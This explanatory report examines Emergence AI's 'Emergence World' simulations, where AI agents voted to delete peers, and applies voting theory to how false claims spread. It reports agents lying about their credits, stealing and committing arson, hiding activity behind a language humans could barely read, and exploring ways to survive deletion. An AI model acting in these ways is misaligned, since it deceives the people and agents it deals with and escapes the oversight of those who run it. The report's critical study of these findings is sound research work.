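# The vote to "kill" a fellow agent in Emergence World 2: misinformation and collective decisions among AI agents

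## What Emergence AI reported in September 2026

Emergence World 2 is a computer simulation in which AI programs share a virtual town for 16 days, exchange messages and make decisions as a group. Emergence AI, a New York company, built it and published the results on 15 September 2026. According to press reports, the programs in one scenario accepted false information from their peers without checking it and voted to "kill" a fellow program, meaning to delete it from the simulation.

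The programs are AI agents, which Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* defines as "models connected to tools and designed to act across many steps". The models here are language models, which take in text and return text, like the one behind ChatGPT. Developers turn a language model into an agent by running it in a loop. Software gives the model a goal, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model replies with an action, such as walking to the town hall, messaging a neighbour or casting a vote. The software carries out the action, adds the result to the record and sends everything back to the model. The record serves as the agent's memory, holding both what the agent has observed and what other agents have told it. Unless the designers label the entries by origin, a rumour and an observation can look much alike a few days later.

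A multi-agent system consists of several agents that exchange messages or act in the same environment. In Emergence World the environment is a town, and the company runs several separate copies of it, called worlds, each with its own population. In a removal vote, agents vote on whether to delete or expel one of the agents in their world. Deletion ends that agent's part in the town but does not change the underlying model. Anthropic's model Claude, for example, keeps answering its users even if an agent that runs on it is voted out.

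### The announcement and its coverage

*AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out* (Fernández de Lis, 2026), published in the Spanish newspaper El País, gives the fullest press description of the set-up. It reports eight worlds with ten agents in each. Seven worlds each ran on a single model: Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.3 from Elon Musk's AI company, Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Medium 3.5. The eighth used a mixture of models. All eight worlds had the same rules. The agents had more than 34 locations and more than 120 tools, and they could read real news. The weather in the town followed the weather in New York.

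Emergence justifies the simulation's length by arguing that most tests of agents are short and tidy. Its representatives compared those tests to exams, according to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*. The company's page on the platform, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, lists what it expects to appear only over time, including coalitions, gradual drift and influence between agents from different model families. A first run, published in May 2026, had already produced unexpected and destructive behaviour.

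For the second run, the company added disruptions it called "black swan" events, a term for rare shocks that nobody predicts. *Nuevos descubrimientos sobre la IA que aumentan las alarmas* (2026), an article from the Colombian station Radio Santa Fe, reprints the company's announcement in Spanish. In it, the company names three disruptions: a phishing attack (a message that poses as trustworthy to obtain secrets or access), a disinformation campaign and a memory breach. The company writes that every model showed vulnerabilities. The reprint does not mention the vote.

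Most readers learned of the vote through Bloomberg, whose report the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) relayed in *研究显示AI智能体在模拟实验中撒谎、偷窃，投票“杀死”同类*. According to the article, agents in one simulated scenario designed by Emergence accepted false information from other agents without verifying it and voted to "kill" another bot. The researchers also reported that after the disruptions agents gave in to social pressure, developed a language that human observers could hardly follow, and tried to conceal their activities. When agents thought that humans might shut the experiment down, they explored ways to survive deletion.

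Bloomberg reported seven identical worlds, while El País and the company reported eight. Bloomberg most likely counted only the worlds that ran on a single model. The discrepancy makes it unclear whether the vote could have happened among agents running on different models.

Emergence released a technical paper with its results, but the account of the vote below relies on press reports, not on that paper. A longer Wallstreetcn article by 杨, *AI模拟实验现失控行为*, gives the same account of the vote, as does *AI智能體投票「殺死」同類* (2026) from 星島日報, the American edition of the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao. Radio Santa Fe credits Bloomberg, and most of its text matches *Mentir, robar y 'matar'* (2026) from RT en Español, the Russian state broadcaster, which also credits Bloomberg. These five articles in two languages go back to one report, so their agreement confirms only what Bloomberg wrote. Euronews'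 *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) and the El País article put the agents' private language in the headline instead.

Bloomberg's account relies on a single source, Emergence, which designed the worlds, introduced the disruptions and interpreted what the agents did. Emergence also helps small businesses build applications with AI, so it has a commercial interest in how companies control such systems. This doesn't make the report false, but the exact wording matters because outside readers have little else to go on.

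### What the press reports leave open

The press accounts of the vote give one sentence to an episode that must have had a beginning, a debate of some kind and an outcome. They do not give:

- The world in which the vote took place, and therefore the model or models that cast the ballots. In a single-model world ten copies of one system vote, and a weakness in that system can turn up in all ten ballots. The Grok world collapsed on the fourth day, according to Fernández de Lis, so a vote there would belong to the opening days of the run.
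- The false statement itself. An invented theft and a wrong opening time for the library are both false information.
- Whether the statement concerned the agent that the others voted to remove.
- Who started it. An agent may have made an honest mistake or told a lie, or the falsehood may have come from the company's disinformation campaign.
- How the votes fell, and what majority the rules required. With ten agents to a world, six votes to four and nine to one are very different events.
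- Whether the deletion went ahead.
- Whether Emergence ran the scenario again, and if so whether it ended the same way.

How to interpret the episode probably depends most on where the false information came from. If Emergence planted it, the episode tested the agents' resistance to attack, and they failed. If an agent invented it unprompted, the episode shows what agents do to one another when nobody interferes, which is a stranger and more worrying finding. The reports trace the false information to "other agents", but that fits both versions, since an agent can pass on in good faith what somebody planted. Radio Santa Fe adds that the agents acted autonomously, without programming to that end, but this doesn't rule out a planted rumour, which can lead to a vote that nobody programmed.

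### Three claims in one sentence

Neither Bloomberg, as relayed by 华尔街见闻, nor Radio Santa Fe says that the agents voted to remove a peer because they believed something false. Bloomberg's sentence only mentions the unchecked falsehood and the vote together. Radio Santa Fe separates them further, reporting that the agents accepted false information and "además" (in addition) stole and voted to eliminate another bot. Readers will tend to infer that the belief caused the vote. That may well be real, and Emergence may have good evidence for it, but the belief, the vote and the causal link between them each need a different kind of evidence.

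Saying that an agent believes a false statement is shorthand for a pattern in its behaviour. The agent repeats the statement as fact, plans around it, and gives the same answer when a researcher asks in private, away from the other agents. Asking in private helps separate belief from going along with the group. Researchers would also need the simulation's event log to show that the statement was false, and a log of tool use to show that the agents could have checked it but didn't. They would also need to compare how the agents treat true statements, because agents that accept nearly everything their neighbours tell them are following a habit that works well enough while most messages are honest, whereas agents that check ordinary news but accept accusations unchecked have a more specific fault.

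The agents' private language complicates this work. Fernández de Lis reports that the share of messages the researchers could not understand reached nearly 55% in the Gemini world, about 50% in the GPT world and over 40% in the Claude world. If the vote took place in one of those three, much of the discussion before it may be unreadable. In the Qwen and Mistral worlds, the share stayed below 5% for almost the whole run.

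Some of the jargon that the researchers deciphered concerns verification. Agents in the mixed world used "cold read" 1,472 times to mean an independent check that settles a dispute. Agents in the Claude world used "name-first" 1,065 times to mean taking responsibility for a claim by putting one's own name to it. These counts don't show how often agents checked claims, since agents can talk about verification without doing any. Still, agents in at least one world probably had the idea of checking, which is a reason not to generalize from one scenario to all eight worlds.

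The claim that agents voted to remove a peer is the easiest to establish. It would take only the ballot record, with the text of the proposal, the proposer's name, the options, each agent's vote and the result. The text matters because "kill" may be the agents' word, the company's or a journalist's. Suspending a neighbour from meetings is milder than erasing it permanently, and the record would show which the agents were voting on. It would also show whether an agent called the vote or the scenario presented it. Even a complete record would not establish why the agents voted as they did. An agent might vote for removal because the target stole, because resources are short, or because the first few voters did.

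It is much harder to show that the falsehood affected how agents voted. The original run could offer some clues. The falsehood would have to have reached the voters before they voted, and the link would be better supported if the agents who received it voted for removal and the others voted against it. The reasons agents gave for their votes would be weaker evidence, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with why it made a choice. Emergence similarly recommends relying on independently verifiable evidence, rather than a model's reasoning or explanations, for critical actions such as financial transactions and database changes. It also recommends controls on the provenance and quality of what agents remember and share. Applied to a removal vote, the first recommendation would require proof of the accusation before anyone counted the ballots.

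Better evidence would come from running the scenario again. Researchers could save the state of a world just before the false statement appears, then restart it many times, in half the runs with the statement and in half without. They need many runs because language models choose their words partly at random, so that two runs from the same starting point can take different courses. The effect of the falsehood is then the difference between two proportions:

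effect = (share of runs with the falsehood that end in a vote for removal) − (share of runs without it that end in a vote for removal)

Suppose, for illustration, that 14 of 20 runs with the falsehood ended in removal. If 13 of 20 runs without it ended the same way, the agents would usually have removed their neighbour anyway, and the falsehood explains very little. It explains most of the removals if only 3 of the runs without it ended that way. The single run in the headlines would look the same in both cases.

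Two further variations would show why the statement led agents to vote for removal. In the first, researchers replace the false accusation with a true one of equal gravity. If the agents vote for removal just as often, the problem is that they readily delete a peer on any accusation, and better fact-checking would not fix it. In the second, researchers keep the false accusation but have one agent check it and announce the result before the vote. A sharp fall in removals would suggest that the lack of verification was the problem. If the votes hardly changed, the more likely causes would be conformity, meaning that agents change their votes because others voted differently, or an older grievance against the target.

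The eight worlds cannot replace such reruns, because seven each use a different model and the eighth mixes models. If agents vote for removal in one world but not in another, the difference could come from the model, the falsehood or chance.

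## Long simulations: how agents vote and remove each other in Emergence World

Removal votes in the first run of Emergence World are documented in more detail than those in the second, which are described in press reports. Emergence AI's technical paper on the first run, dated May 2026, includes the agents' instructions, the town's rules and an audit of the agents' lies. The run consisted of five worlds, each with ten agents, and lasted 15 days. In one world, agents voted to delete a neighbour called Mira, who also voted for the deletion.

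### Ten characters and their tools

All five worlds started with the same ten characters, including Kade, a risk researcher, Flora, a resource strategist, Anchor, a conflict mediator, and Mira, a behaviour analyst. The company changed only the language model behind them. There were therefore five Miras, one in each world, and press accounts have mixed them up.

At the start of each turn, the software assembles a long prompt with the time, the weather, where the agent's neighbours are, its role, its memories and how urgent its needs are. The agent must use a tool call even to speak, and the software discards anything else the agent writes.

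Agents have more than 120 tools. About 30 are always available, including those for walking, sending messages and writing a diary. Another 40 or so appear when the agent's recent reasoning makes them relevant. Up to 50 more depend on circumstances such as location. An agent must be at the library to do research, at the police station to file a complaint, and at the town hall to make proposals or vote. The software enforces these conditions, so an agent cannot use persuasion to get around them.

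The agents have a reason to act because their energy falls constantly, and an agent whose energy reaches zero dies. Recharging costs ComputeCredits, the town's currency. Each agent starts with three credits and can earn more by presenting its achievements at a regular contest, where its peers vote on who deserves a grant. It can also ask a neighbour for credits or steal them.

Agents have three kinds of memory. Episodic memory is a timestamped record of events, actions and conversations, which the software writes and the agent searches. Diaries hold the agent's own summaries. Relationship records hold labels such as "collaborator" or "rival", a level of trust and a history of dealings. In the instruction, each stored memory appears as a number, a date and a text, with no field for its source, so the format does not distinguish rumours from observations. Agents can also pass a stored memory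 directly to another agent nearby.

### From proposal to deletion

An agent makes a proposal by submitting a title, a description and a category. The Town Hall Administrator, a language model that the residents cannot see, checks that the text is clear and does not duplicate another proposal. Agents can then read the proposal, comment on it and vote. The agent who proposed it is automatically counted as voting yes. The proposal passes when 70% are in favour and fails once it can no longer reach that share. If it passes, the Administrator carries it out, which can mean amending the town's constitution, registering a new tool, changing the simulation's settings, or creating or removing an agent.

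The number of votes needed depends on the population:

votes needed = 0.7 × number of agents who count, rounded up

With ten agents, a removal takes seven votes. The proposer casts one and needs six more, so the removal can pass even if the target and two allies vote against it. With four agents, it takes three votes. With three agents, it takes all three, so an agent can block its own removal by voting against it.

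The paper is inconsistent about which agents count in the vote. The constitution refers to 70% of all agents, but the platform description refers to the "eligible present population". If that means the agents in the building, three agents meeting there alone could vote to delete one who was elsewhere.

No step in this procedure tests whether an accusation is true. A new tool must pass a code review before other agents can use it, but the paper describes no check on removing an agent other than the vote. The constitution calls for independent judgement and requires a verifiable artifact for any claim of discovery or progress, but agents did not need evidence to accuse another agent.

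These rules come from the first run. The company's chief executive said in an interview, JDN's *Satya Nitta (CEO d'Emergence AI)* (2026), that the second run kept the characters and their roles. But the company can change the voting threshold between runs, and the agents could amend the constitution themselves, so the 70% rule may not have applied to the vote reported in September.

It may matter more that the roles continued between runs. Mira's role description in the first run included instructions to set up trust tests and "spread strategic information". If that text carried over, every world in the second run had a resident whose job included planting information to see how the others reacted, in addition to the company's own disinformation campaign.

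### Five worlds under one set of rules

The worlds ended very differently. The table combines the paper with the crime counts from Emergence AI's announcement of the first run.

| Model behind the agents | Alive at the end | Votes on proposals | Crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | a moderate number, 55–85% in favour | 683 |
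| Mixture of all four models | 3 | the most of any world, close to 55% in favour | 352 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, after about four days | few proposals, high approval | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within seven days | none | 2 |

The crime counts are inexact. For the mixed world, the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237, but the announcement gives 352.

Emergence considers an approval rate between 55% and 85% healthy and anything higher rubber-stamping, which is how it classifies the Claude world's 98%. That rate may reflect the agents' opinions less well than this suggests. The Claude world's agents cast 5.7 votes per proposal, and a proposal passed automatically once six agents had joined its author. Voting on many proposals probably ended at that point, before the other three agents had voted. The 98% would then describe only the agents who voted early, regardless of whether the rest agreed,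 objected or did not care. In a removal vote, seven quick supporters could decide the outcome before anyone defended the accused.

The GPT-5-mini agents submitted proposals but never voted on them, and they died because they neglected their own survival. In the Grok world, Blackbox, the intelligence specialist, punched Anchor within hours of the start, and Anchor hit back. A little over an hour later, Flora stole Anchor's credits.

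Agents could die by running out of energy or by a vote. The paper reports how many survived but doesn't break down the deaths by cause. Agents in the GPT-5-mini world cast no votes, so all ten deaths there must have come from lack of energy. The other 17 deaths were in the Grok and mixed worlds. The company describes only one removal by vote, Mira's, but there may have been others.

### The audit of lies

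In the paper, a crime is a successful punch, theft or act of arson. Agents use a separate tool for each, so the software can count them. They lie in ordinary speech, messages and posts rather than through a dedicated tool, so lies can't be counted this way.

Emergence looked for lies in two stages. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, went through all 70,489 logged actions in batches of 50 and flagged possible deception. The researchers then compared each flag with the credit ledger, the tables of proposals and votes, and the action log.

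| World | Flagged | Confirmed lies | Declared experiments | False alarms | Impossible to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 29 | 18 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 28 | 12 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini | 16 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Grok | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Fewer than half of the classifier's 81 flags were confirmed lies. Some of the false alarms were honest accusations. One Gemini agent complained that Anvil had stolen five credits and committed arson, and the classifier labeled this a fabrication, although the records showed that Anvil had done both. An automatic lie detector with this fault would be a poor safeguard in a removal vote because it could discredit a truthful accuser.

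The Claude world had the most confirmed lies of the five, although *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) presented it as the safest. Nearly all of these lies were false claims of poverty. An agent would tell one neighbour after another that it had no credits left and would soon shut down, and ask each for one credit, when the ledger showed that it still had some.

The instructions may partly explain why the same agents committed no crimes. Euronews (2026) reported that the rules forbade deception, and the paper describes the set-up the same way. But the warnings that the paper reproduces from the agents' instructions concern violence, theft and the arson tool, and none of the constitution's five original articles forbids lying. The paper defines these "soft violations" as acts that break no explicit prohibition. Agents could therefore have lied about their credits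 while obeying every rule they were shown.

The count also overstates how often the Claude agents lied, because a false plea to five neighbours produces five flags. The researchers estimate that the 29 flags in the Claude world came from about six episodes. In the mixed world, Claude-based agents told none of the 12 confirmed lies, while Gemini-based agents told ten.

The 11 declared experiments are more relevant to the September scenario. In the Claude world, Anvil asked Spark to publish a claim that both knew to be false, as part of a registered experiment on how the population would respond. The town's laws rewarded this kind of research, and the paper leaves open whether it counts as a violation. The company did not prompt the agents to spread false information during the run, and the agents had no plan to rob or harm a neighbour. If something similar happened in the second run, "false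 information from other agents" could refer to an experiment that got out of control.

The audit checked what agents said but did not measure how often their neighbours believed it. Neighbours could roughly check a plea of poverty, because each agent's instruction listed the other residents with a bracket for their credits. It is unclear whether the brackets were narrow enough to expose a lie about one or two credits. The counts of lies are also minimums, because the classifier was given only the first 300 characters of an action's details and could easily miss a misleading omission. It may also have flagged too few lies in the Gemini world, whose agents ran on a model from the same family as the classifier.

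#### Stories without a basis in the town

The paper classes the Gemini world as "shared hallucination with sustained conflict". Its agents kept up elaborate shared stories that had no basis in the records, while crimes continued to accumulate. This differs from lying because the agents may all be unaware that the story is false. Such stories are also harder to catch in the audit, and half of the flags in the Gemini world could not be checked. The paper gives the example of an agent that boasted of having rewritten the ledger. No tool in the town could do that, so the boast left no trace in the records.

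The authors used their judgement to label the Gemini world "shared hallucination", choosing the best fit for each world from a deliberately coarse list. Some of the labels fit loosely. For example, they labelled the GPT-5-mini world "dysfunction", which by their definition requires an intact population, although all ten agents there died. "Shared hallucination" is therefore better read as a description of one run than as a measured property of Gemini.

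The most concrete example of agents acting on something untrue comes from the mixed world. Agents there proposed creating a new resident called Lux, and the town hall marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared on the roster. The survivors spent several days preparing for the arrival. They passed a welcome protocol, and Kade and the community anchor, Lovely, published a letter to the newcomer. The audit lists Lux as a fabricated agent. Because the town hall's record was misleading, a sceptical resident would have had to check the list of residents, not just the proposal, to discover that Lux didn't exist.

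Two other confirmed falsehoods concerned public town business. An agent in the Gemini world claimed in a complaint that Spark had never stolen anything, but the theft records show otherwise. In the mixed world, an agent announced that a proposal had passed, although the town had rejected it 37 hours earlier and the agent had voted on it. Such statements could affect a removal vote by clearing a guilty agent or by persuading agents that a question was already settled.

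Agents found it harder to trade for votes than to lie. Agents in the Grok world made about 25 offers to trade something for a vote, but the researchers could confirm only two deals across all five worlds. Flora and Genome swapped votes in the Grok world, and an agent in the mixed world received a payment but publicly rejected it and returned it.

### Mira's vote for its own removal

In the mixed world, Mira and Flora both ran on Gemini 3 Flash. Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026) says they fell in love. They committed 216 of the 237 violations in the paper's breakdown, 114 by Flora and 102 by Mira. The paper gives the number of Flora's fires as 28 in one place and 56 in another.

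According to Emergence AI's announcement, Mira cast the decisive vote for its own removal after the town's governance and Mira's relationships broke down. In its diary, Mira called the vote "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence".

Press accounts disagree about where this happened. Malwarebytes, a security company, counts a self-deletion among the 683 incidents of the Gemini world. Сатаров (2026), in *Огонь, кражи и насилие*, a Russian summary of the Live Science article, places Mira and Flora in the mixed world. The paper reports that all ten agents in the Gemini world survived, so if the episode comes from the run its figures describe, Mira must have been voted out in the mixed world. The confusion is understandable because the Mira that died ran on Gemini.

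From the start, the Administrator could remove an agent if a proposal to do so reached 70%. The original constitution sets this threshold but has no article on removing residents, so someone who read only the constitution could conclude that the agents had invented the power. The agents did not need a special law to remove someone, and the paper names none. A removal act in this system is a proposal to delete an agent.

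The announcement does not give the tally, but the word "decisive" allows some inferences. The mixed world apparently kept passing proposals when fewer than seven agents were left, which suggests that the 70% threshold applied only to living agents. Three agents survived to the end, so at least four were alive when the vote on Mira took place. For any population from four to ten, the formula above implies that if Mira's vote completed the 70%, at least two other agents had already voted to delete it and at least one had not. With four agents alive, exactly two others would have voted for deletion and one would not. Mira could have blocked or at least delayed its removal by abstaining.

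Emergence presents the case as a milestone in which an agent voluntarily took part in its own termination. The vote was recorded, but the motive comes from the diary, which the same model wrote. After writing for days about a failing town and relationship, a language model may simply continue the story to a fitting end. Mira's role also called for experiments on others, and the announcement reports that an agent of that name tested whether its billboard posts could manipulate the humans watching. That is a reason to be cautious about anything it wrote about its own motives.

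Mira's neighbours voted to delete her, and they had a real grievance, since she had burned buildings and stolen credits. The published accounts don't mention any false information that led to the vote. This matters for the September scenario because it makes it harder to assume that the false information in the second run caused the vote there.

### How far a simulated town counts as evidence

The designers wrote a good deal of conflict into the agents' instructions. Anchor's role was to "manufacture productive conflict", by means that included physical confrontations. Blackbox was to gather secrets and take what it could, and Flora was to build loyalty or "destabilize rivals". Every agent also had a need for influence. The listed ways to satisfy it included punching and intimidating others, directly followed by a reminder that physical violence is criminal.

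To create moral dilemmas, Emergence gave the agents tools to punch, steal and burn. The description of the arson tool reserves it for a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", which may prompt a language model to play that part. The designers also built the option to delete agents by vote. An experiment of this kind can show how often agents use such a power once they have it, but not whether they would seek it.

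Emergence can argue that all worlds had the same roles and tools, so these cannot explain why the Claude agents committed no crimes and the Gemini agents committed 683. In the paper, Kade, a risk researcher, committed violations in 0.07% of its actions when it ran on Claude in the mixed world, and in 3.6% when it ran on Grok among other Grok agents. So the role alone does not produce the violence. But Kade's neighbours changed along with the model. The comparison also cannot show whether a model is prone to violence or is following its script, since a model that plays a quarrelsome character faithfully will be more violent than one that ignores the role.

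The choice of models also limits how far the findings apply. Emergence mostly chose the cheaper "Fast", "Flash" and "mini" variants, because ten agents with more than 120 tools are expensive to run for 15 days. It acknowledges that flagship models might behave differently. The second run used newer models but also added disruptions, so comparing the two runs cannot isolate the effect of a better model.

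#### The case for long runs

Emergence answers such criticism by arguing that short tests miss slow effects. Its strongest evidence is when the lies appeared in the Claude world. The classifier flagged no actions there during the first nine days, two on the tenth, and 29 by the end, so a one-week test would have recorded no crime or deception.

Kade's behaviour in the mixed world followed a similar course. On the tenth day, after Flora had burned Kade's home twice and the library twice, Kade threatened Flora and stole from Flora twice. These were Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions. Kade ran on the same model in the Claude world and committed no violations there.

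Other results in the paper appeared much sooner. The Grok agents were fighting on the first day, and the authors write that the fate of each world was essentially fixed within the first week. There is therefore a strong case for using long simulations to study rare acts by otherwise well-behaved agents, but only a weak one for using them to study the violence that made the headlines.

A long run also lets agents influence one another. Deepak Akkil, one of the researchers, told Shaastra that an agent that receives a hug tends to hug others within the next hour, and that crime spreads in the same way. The paper uses the term "normative drift" for the idea that agents adopt the standards of those around them. It reports that Grok-based agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions when they lived only with each other, and that this fell to 0.4% in the mixed world. The rate for Claude-based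 agents rose from zero to 0.04%.

The rise for Claude comes entirely from Kade's three acts against Flora. The announcement concludes from them that safe agents can learn unsafe norms from their peers. Retaliation explains them at least as well, because nobody in the Claude world had burned Kade's home. The drop for Grok is much larger and harder to dismiss, though it is based on three agents in one world.

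Crimes in the mixed world rose steeply and then levelled off, and the authors suggest that the population may have developed some restraint of its own. This interpretation has a similar weakness, because crimes levelled off when seven of the ten agents had died, according to the announcement. One of the dead was Mira, who had committed over 40% of the violations in the paper's breakdown. With so few residents left, and one of its two main offenders gone, the town would record fewer crimes even if none of the survivors had changed.

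#### One run per world

The published figures come from one representative run of each world. Emergence carried out several runs of each and reports that the numbers varied while the general outcome stayed the same. This is reassuring up to a point. Suppose that there were five runs of a world and that all five ended alike. The largest share p of differently ending runs that is still compatible with this result, at the usual 95% level, follows from

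(1 − p)⁵ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.45

Five matching runs could therefore come from a set-up in which almost half of all runs end differently. The ten agents in each world do not count as ten separate tests, because they react to one another. One run shows only that a single event, such as Mira's vote, can happen.

*Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), a later study with its own simulated world, reports that the first run's worlds shared the same rules but ended with anywhere from ten survivors to none. Those worlds used different models, so the spread does not show how much of the variation is due to chance. To find that out, researchers would have to publish results from many runs with the same model and rules.

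According to Сатаров's coverage of the Live Science article, experts consider simulated towns useful for finding possible failures, but the results do not forecast how AI will behave in reality. They say firm conclusions would require repeatable experiments and an explanation of what caused each change in behaviour. By that standard, the first run identifies failures worth testing for, including false pleas for help and removals that nobody has to justify, but does not establish how often agents commit them. Emergence itself writes that its observations are not causal claims about the models.

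The company is less cautious about the remedy. Angelo quotes its call for "formally verified safety architectures", meaning software mathematically proven to follow set rules. The company has a commercial interest in such controls, though the idea may well be sound, since an agent cannot misuse a tool that the software blocks. But the study did not compare worlds with and without this protection, so its results do not show how well the remedy works.

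Emergence's commercial interest is less of a problem for the first run, because outsiders can check some of the company's claims against the agents' instructions and the logs of the representative runs, both of which it released. The logs include proposals and individual votes, so if Mira's removal took place in one of those runs, anyone can look up who proposed it and how each neighbour voted.

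## Theory: how one false claim can become a majority

In the first run of Emergence World, removing an agent took seven votes out of ten, so six agents who believed a false accusation could not remove anyone on their own. How well this rule protects against false accusations depends on whether voters make their mistakes independently, a question that mathematicians and economists studied long before language models existed.

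### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the basic result in 1785. A group must choose between two answers, one of them correct. Each member picks the correct answer with the same probability p, which is greater than one half. The members' errors are independent, meaning that one member's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely. With an odd number n of voters, the majority is then right with probability

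P(majority right) = sum of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. If each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of nine 90%. As the group grows, the figure approaches certainty.

The independence assumption fails easily. A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that their votes can still be correlated, because voters share witnesses, concepts and working conditions. If one juror is wrong, it is more likely that the witness they all heard was misleading, and so the other jurors are more likely to be wrong.

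Dietrich and List (2002), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, showed how shared evidence limits the jury theorem. In one of their examples, the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime, and every juror finds it convincing evidence of guilt. Adding jurors brings the verdict closer to the best possible interpretation of the evidence, but it can't correct for misleading evidence. If the evidence is misleading in 10% of cases, even a jury of a thousand competent people will be wrong in about 10% of cases.

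### One source behind ten votes

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters for a removal vote. Ten agents hear a false charge against a neighbour, and seven votes are enough to remove the neighbour. Each agent has a 30% chance of believing the charge, and only those that believe it vote for removal.

If the agents' errors are independent, the chance of seven or more believers is

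C(10, 7) × 0.3⁷ × 0.7³ + C(10, 8) × 0.3⁸ × 0.7² + C(10, 9) × 0.3⁹ × 0.7 + 0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.011

so the charge carries about 1.1% of the time. Now suppose that all ten rely on one notice on the town billboard, which they believe or disbelieve as a whole. The vote is then ten to nil or nil to ten, and the charge carries 30% of the time. No agent has become more gullible, yet the group is 28 times as likely to remove an innocent neighbour.

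Partial dependence has much of the same effect. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) relates correlation between voters to the influence of an opinion leader, whom the other voters sometimes copy. Suppose that nine of the ten agents copy the tenth half of the time and otherwise judge for themselves. Each agent still believes the charge 30% of the time, but the charge now carries in about 18% of votes.

Dependence between voters also changes how strongly a lopsided result supports the majority's view. For independent voters, *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the chance that the majority is right as 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵈ), where p is the chance that each voter is right and d is the winning margin in votes. At p = 0.7, a majority of 8 to 6 is right 84.5% of the time, and a vote of 10 to 0 more than 99.9%. If all ten voters rely on a single source that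 is right 70% of the time, their unanimous vote is also right 70% of the time. Even a full tally of the September vote would therefore be hard to interpret without knowing where the voters got their information.

### Votes cast one after another

A group can make the wrong choice even if every member has independent evidence and reasons perfectly. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed how this happens when people choose in turn and see earlier choices but not the reasons for them. The result can be an information cascade, in which each person follows the earlier choices whatever their own evidence suggests.

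Their model applies easily to a removal vote. Guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start. Each agent has one private clue, which is right two times in three. The agent votes for the verdict it considers more likely, or tosses a coin if the two seem equally likely.

The first agent follows its clue, so the second can infer that clue from the vote. If the second agent's own clue agrees, it votes the same way. If not, the two clues cancel out and it tosses the coin. Suppose both vote "guilty", and the third agent has a clue that points to innocence. It has to compare how likely this situation is under each verdict:

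- If the accused is guilty: 2/3 × 5/6 × 1/3 = 5/27
- If the accused is innocent: 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/27

In each line, the factors are the chances of the first guilty vote, of the second (including the coin toss) and of the third agent's clue. The odds are five to four for guilt, a probability of 56%, so the third agent votes "guilty" against its own evidence. It would have voted "guilty" with either clue, so the fourth agent learns nothing from its vote. The fourth agent therefore faces the same calculation and also votes "guilty", as does every agent after it.

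When the accused is innocent, the first two agents both vote "guilty" with probability 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9. They both vote "innocent" with probability 2/3 × 5/6 = 5/9. In the remaining 2/9 of cases they split, and the next pair starts afresh. The chance that the sequence eventually settles on the wrong verdict is therefore

(2/9) ÷ (2/9 + 5/9) = 2/7 ≈ 28.6%

An agent that acts only on its own clue is wrong one time in three. A thousand agents voting in turn, each seeing the earlier votes, have more than enough clues between them to settle the question, but their error rate is less than five percentage points lower. Nine agents deciding by simple majority, without seeing each other's votes, would be wrong just under 15% of the time.

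The order of voting also matters. If the best-informed person chooses first, everyone else copies that choice and the group never learns what the others knew, so Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that it may be better for the best-informed person to go last. In the first run of Emergence World, the accuser's automatic yes always came first. If the other residents could see that vote and treated it as evidence, one more visible yes would have been enough to start a cascade.

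Cascades are also fragile, since even a long one rests on a couple of early votes. A public clue slightly weaker than any one agent's private clue can make the next agent consult its own evidence again. In the paper's calculation with clues that are right 75% of the time, the thousandth person is in the correct cascade with probability 0.81. That rises to 0.86 with an average of one public clue per thousand people, and to 0.98 with ten. Other causes of uniform behaviour, such as punishment for dissent or a wish to fit in, get stronger as more people join. An experimenter could therefore tell a cascade from that kind of conformity by announcing modest contrary evidence in the middle of a vote and seeing whether later votes change.

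### Talk before the vote

Agents in a simulated town can tell each other what they know before they vote. In the cascade model, if each agent announced its clue along with its vote, the accumulated public clues would eventually overturn a wrong verdict. But an agent can also hear the same rumour by several routes, and may count it each time.

The DeGroot model, named after the statistician Morris DeGroot, describes this second effect. Each agent's opinion is a number, here the probability that the accused is guilty. In every round, each agent replaces its opinion with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' opinions:

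new opinion of agent i = sum over all agents j of (weight i gives to j) × (opinion of j)

Each agent's weights add up to one and stay the same from round to round. Agents don't check where a neighbour's opinion came from, so they count an opinion again when others in the town pass it back to them.

In another example with invented numbers, one of ten agents, the gossip, is certain that the accused is guilty, and the other nine put the chance at 10%. Each of the nine gives half of its weight to its own opinion and half to the gossip's. The gossip gives half to its own opinion and divides the rest equally among the nine. After one round, all ten stand at 55%, and they stay there. If agents vote for what they think is more likely, a vote before the conversation would fail by one to nine and a vote afterwards would pass by ten to nil, although nobody has learned anything new about the accused.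 The plain average of the ten starting opinions is 19%. If the gossip belonged to a committed minority, and so never listened to the others, repeated averaging would bring everyone all the way to certainty.

The same averaging improves judgement when agents start with independent estimates and no agent has much more influence than the others, because individual errors then tend to cancel out.

#### Evidence that only one member holds

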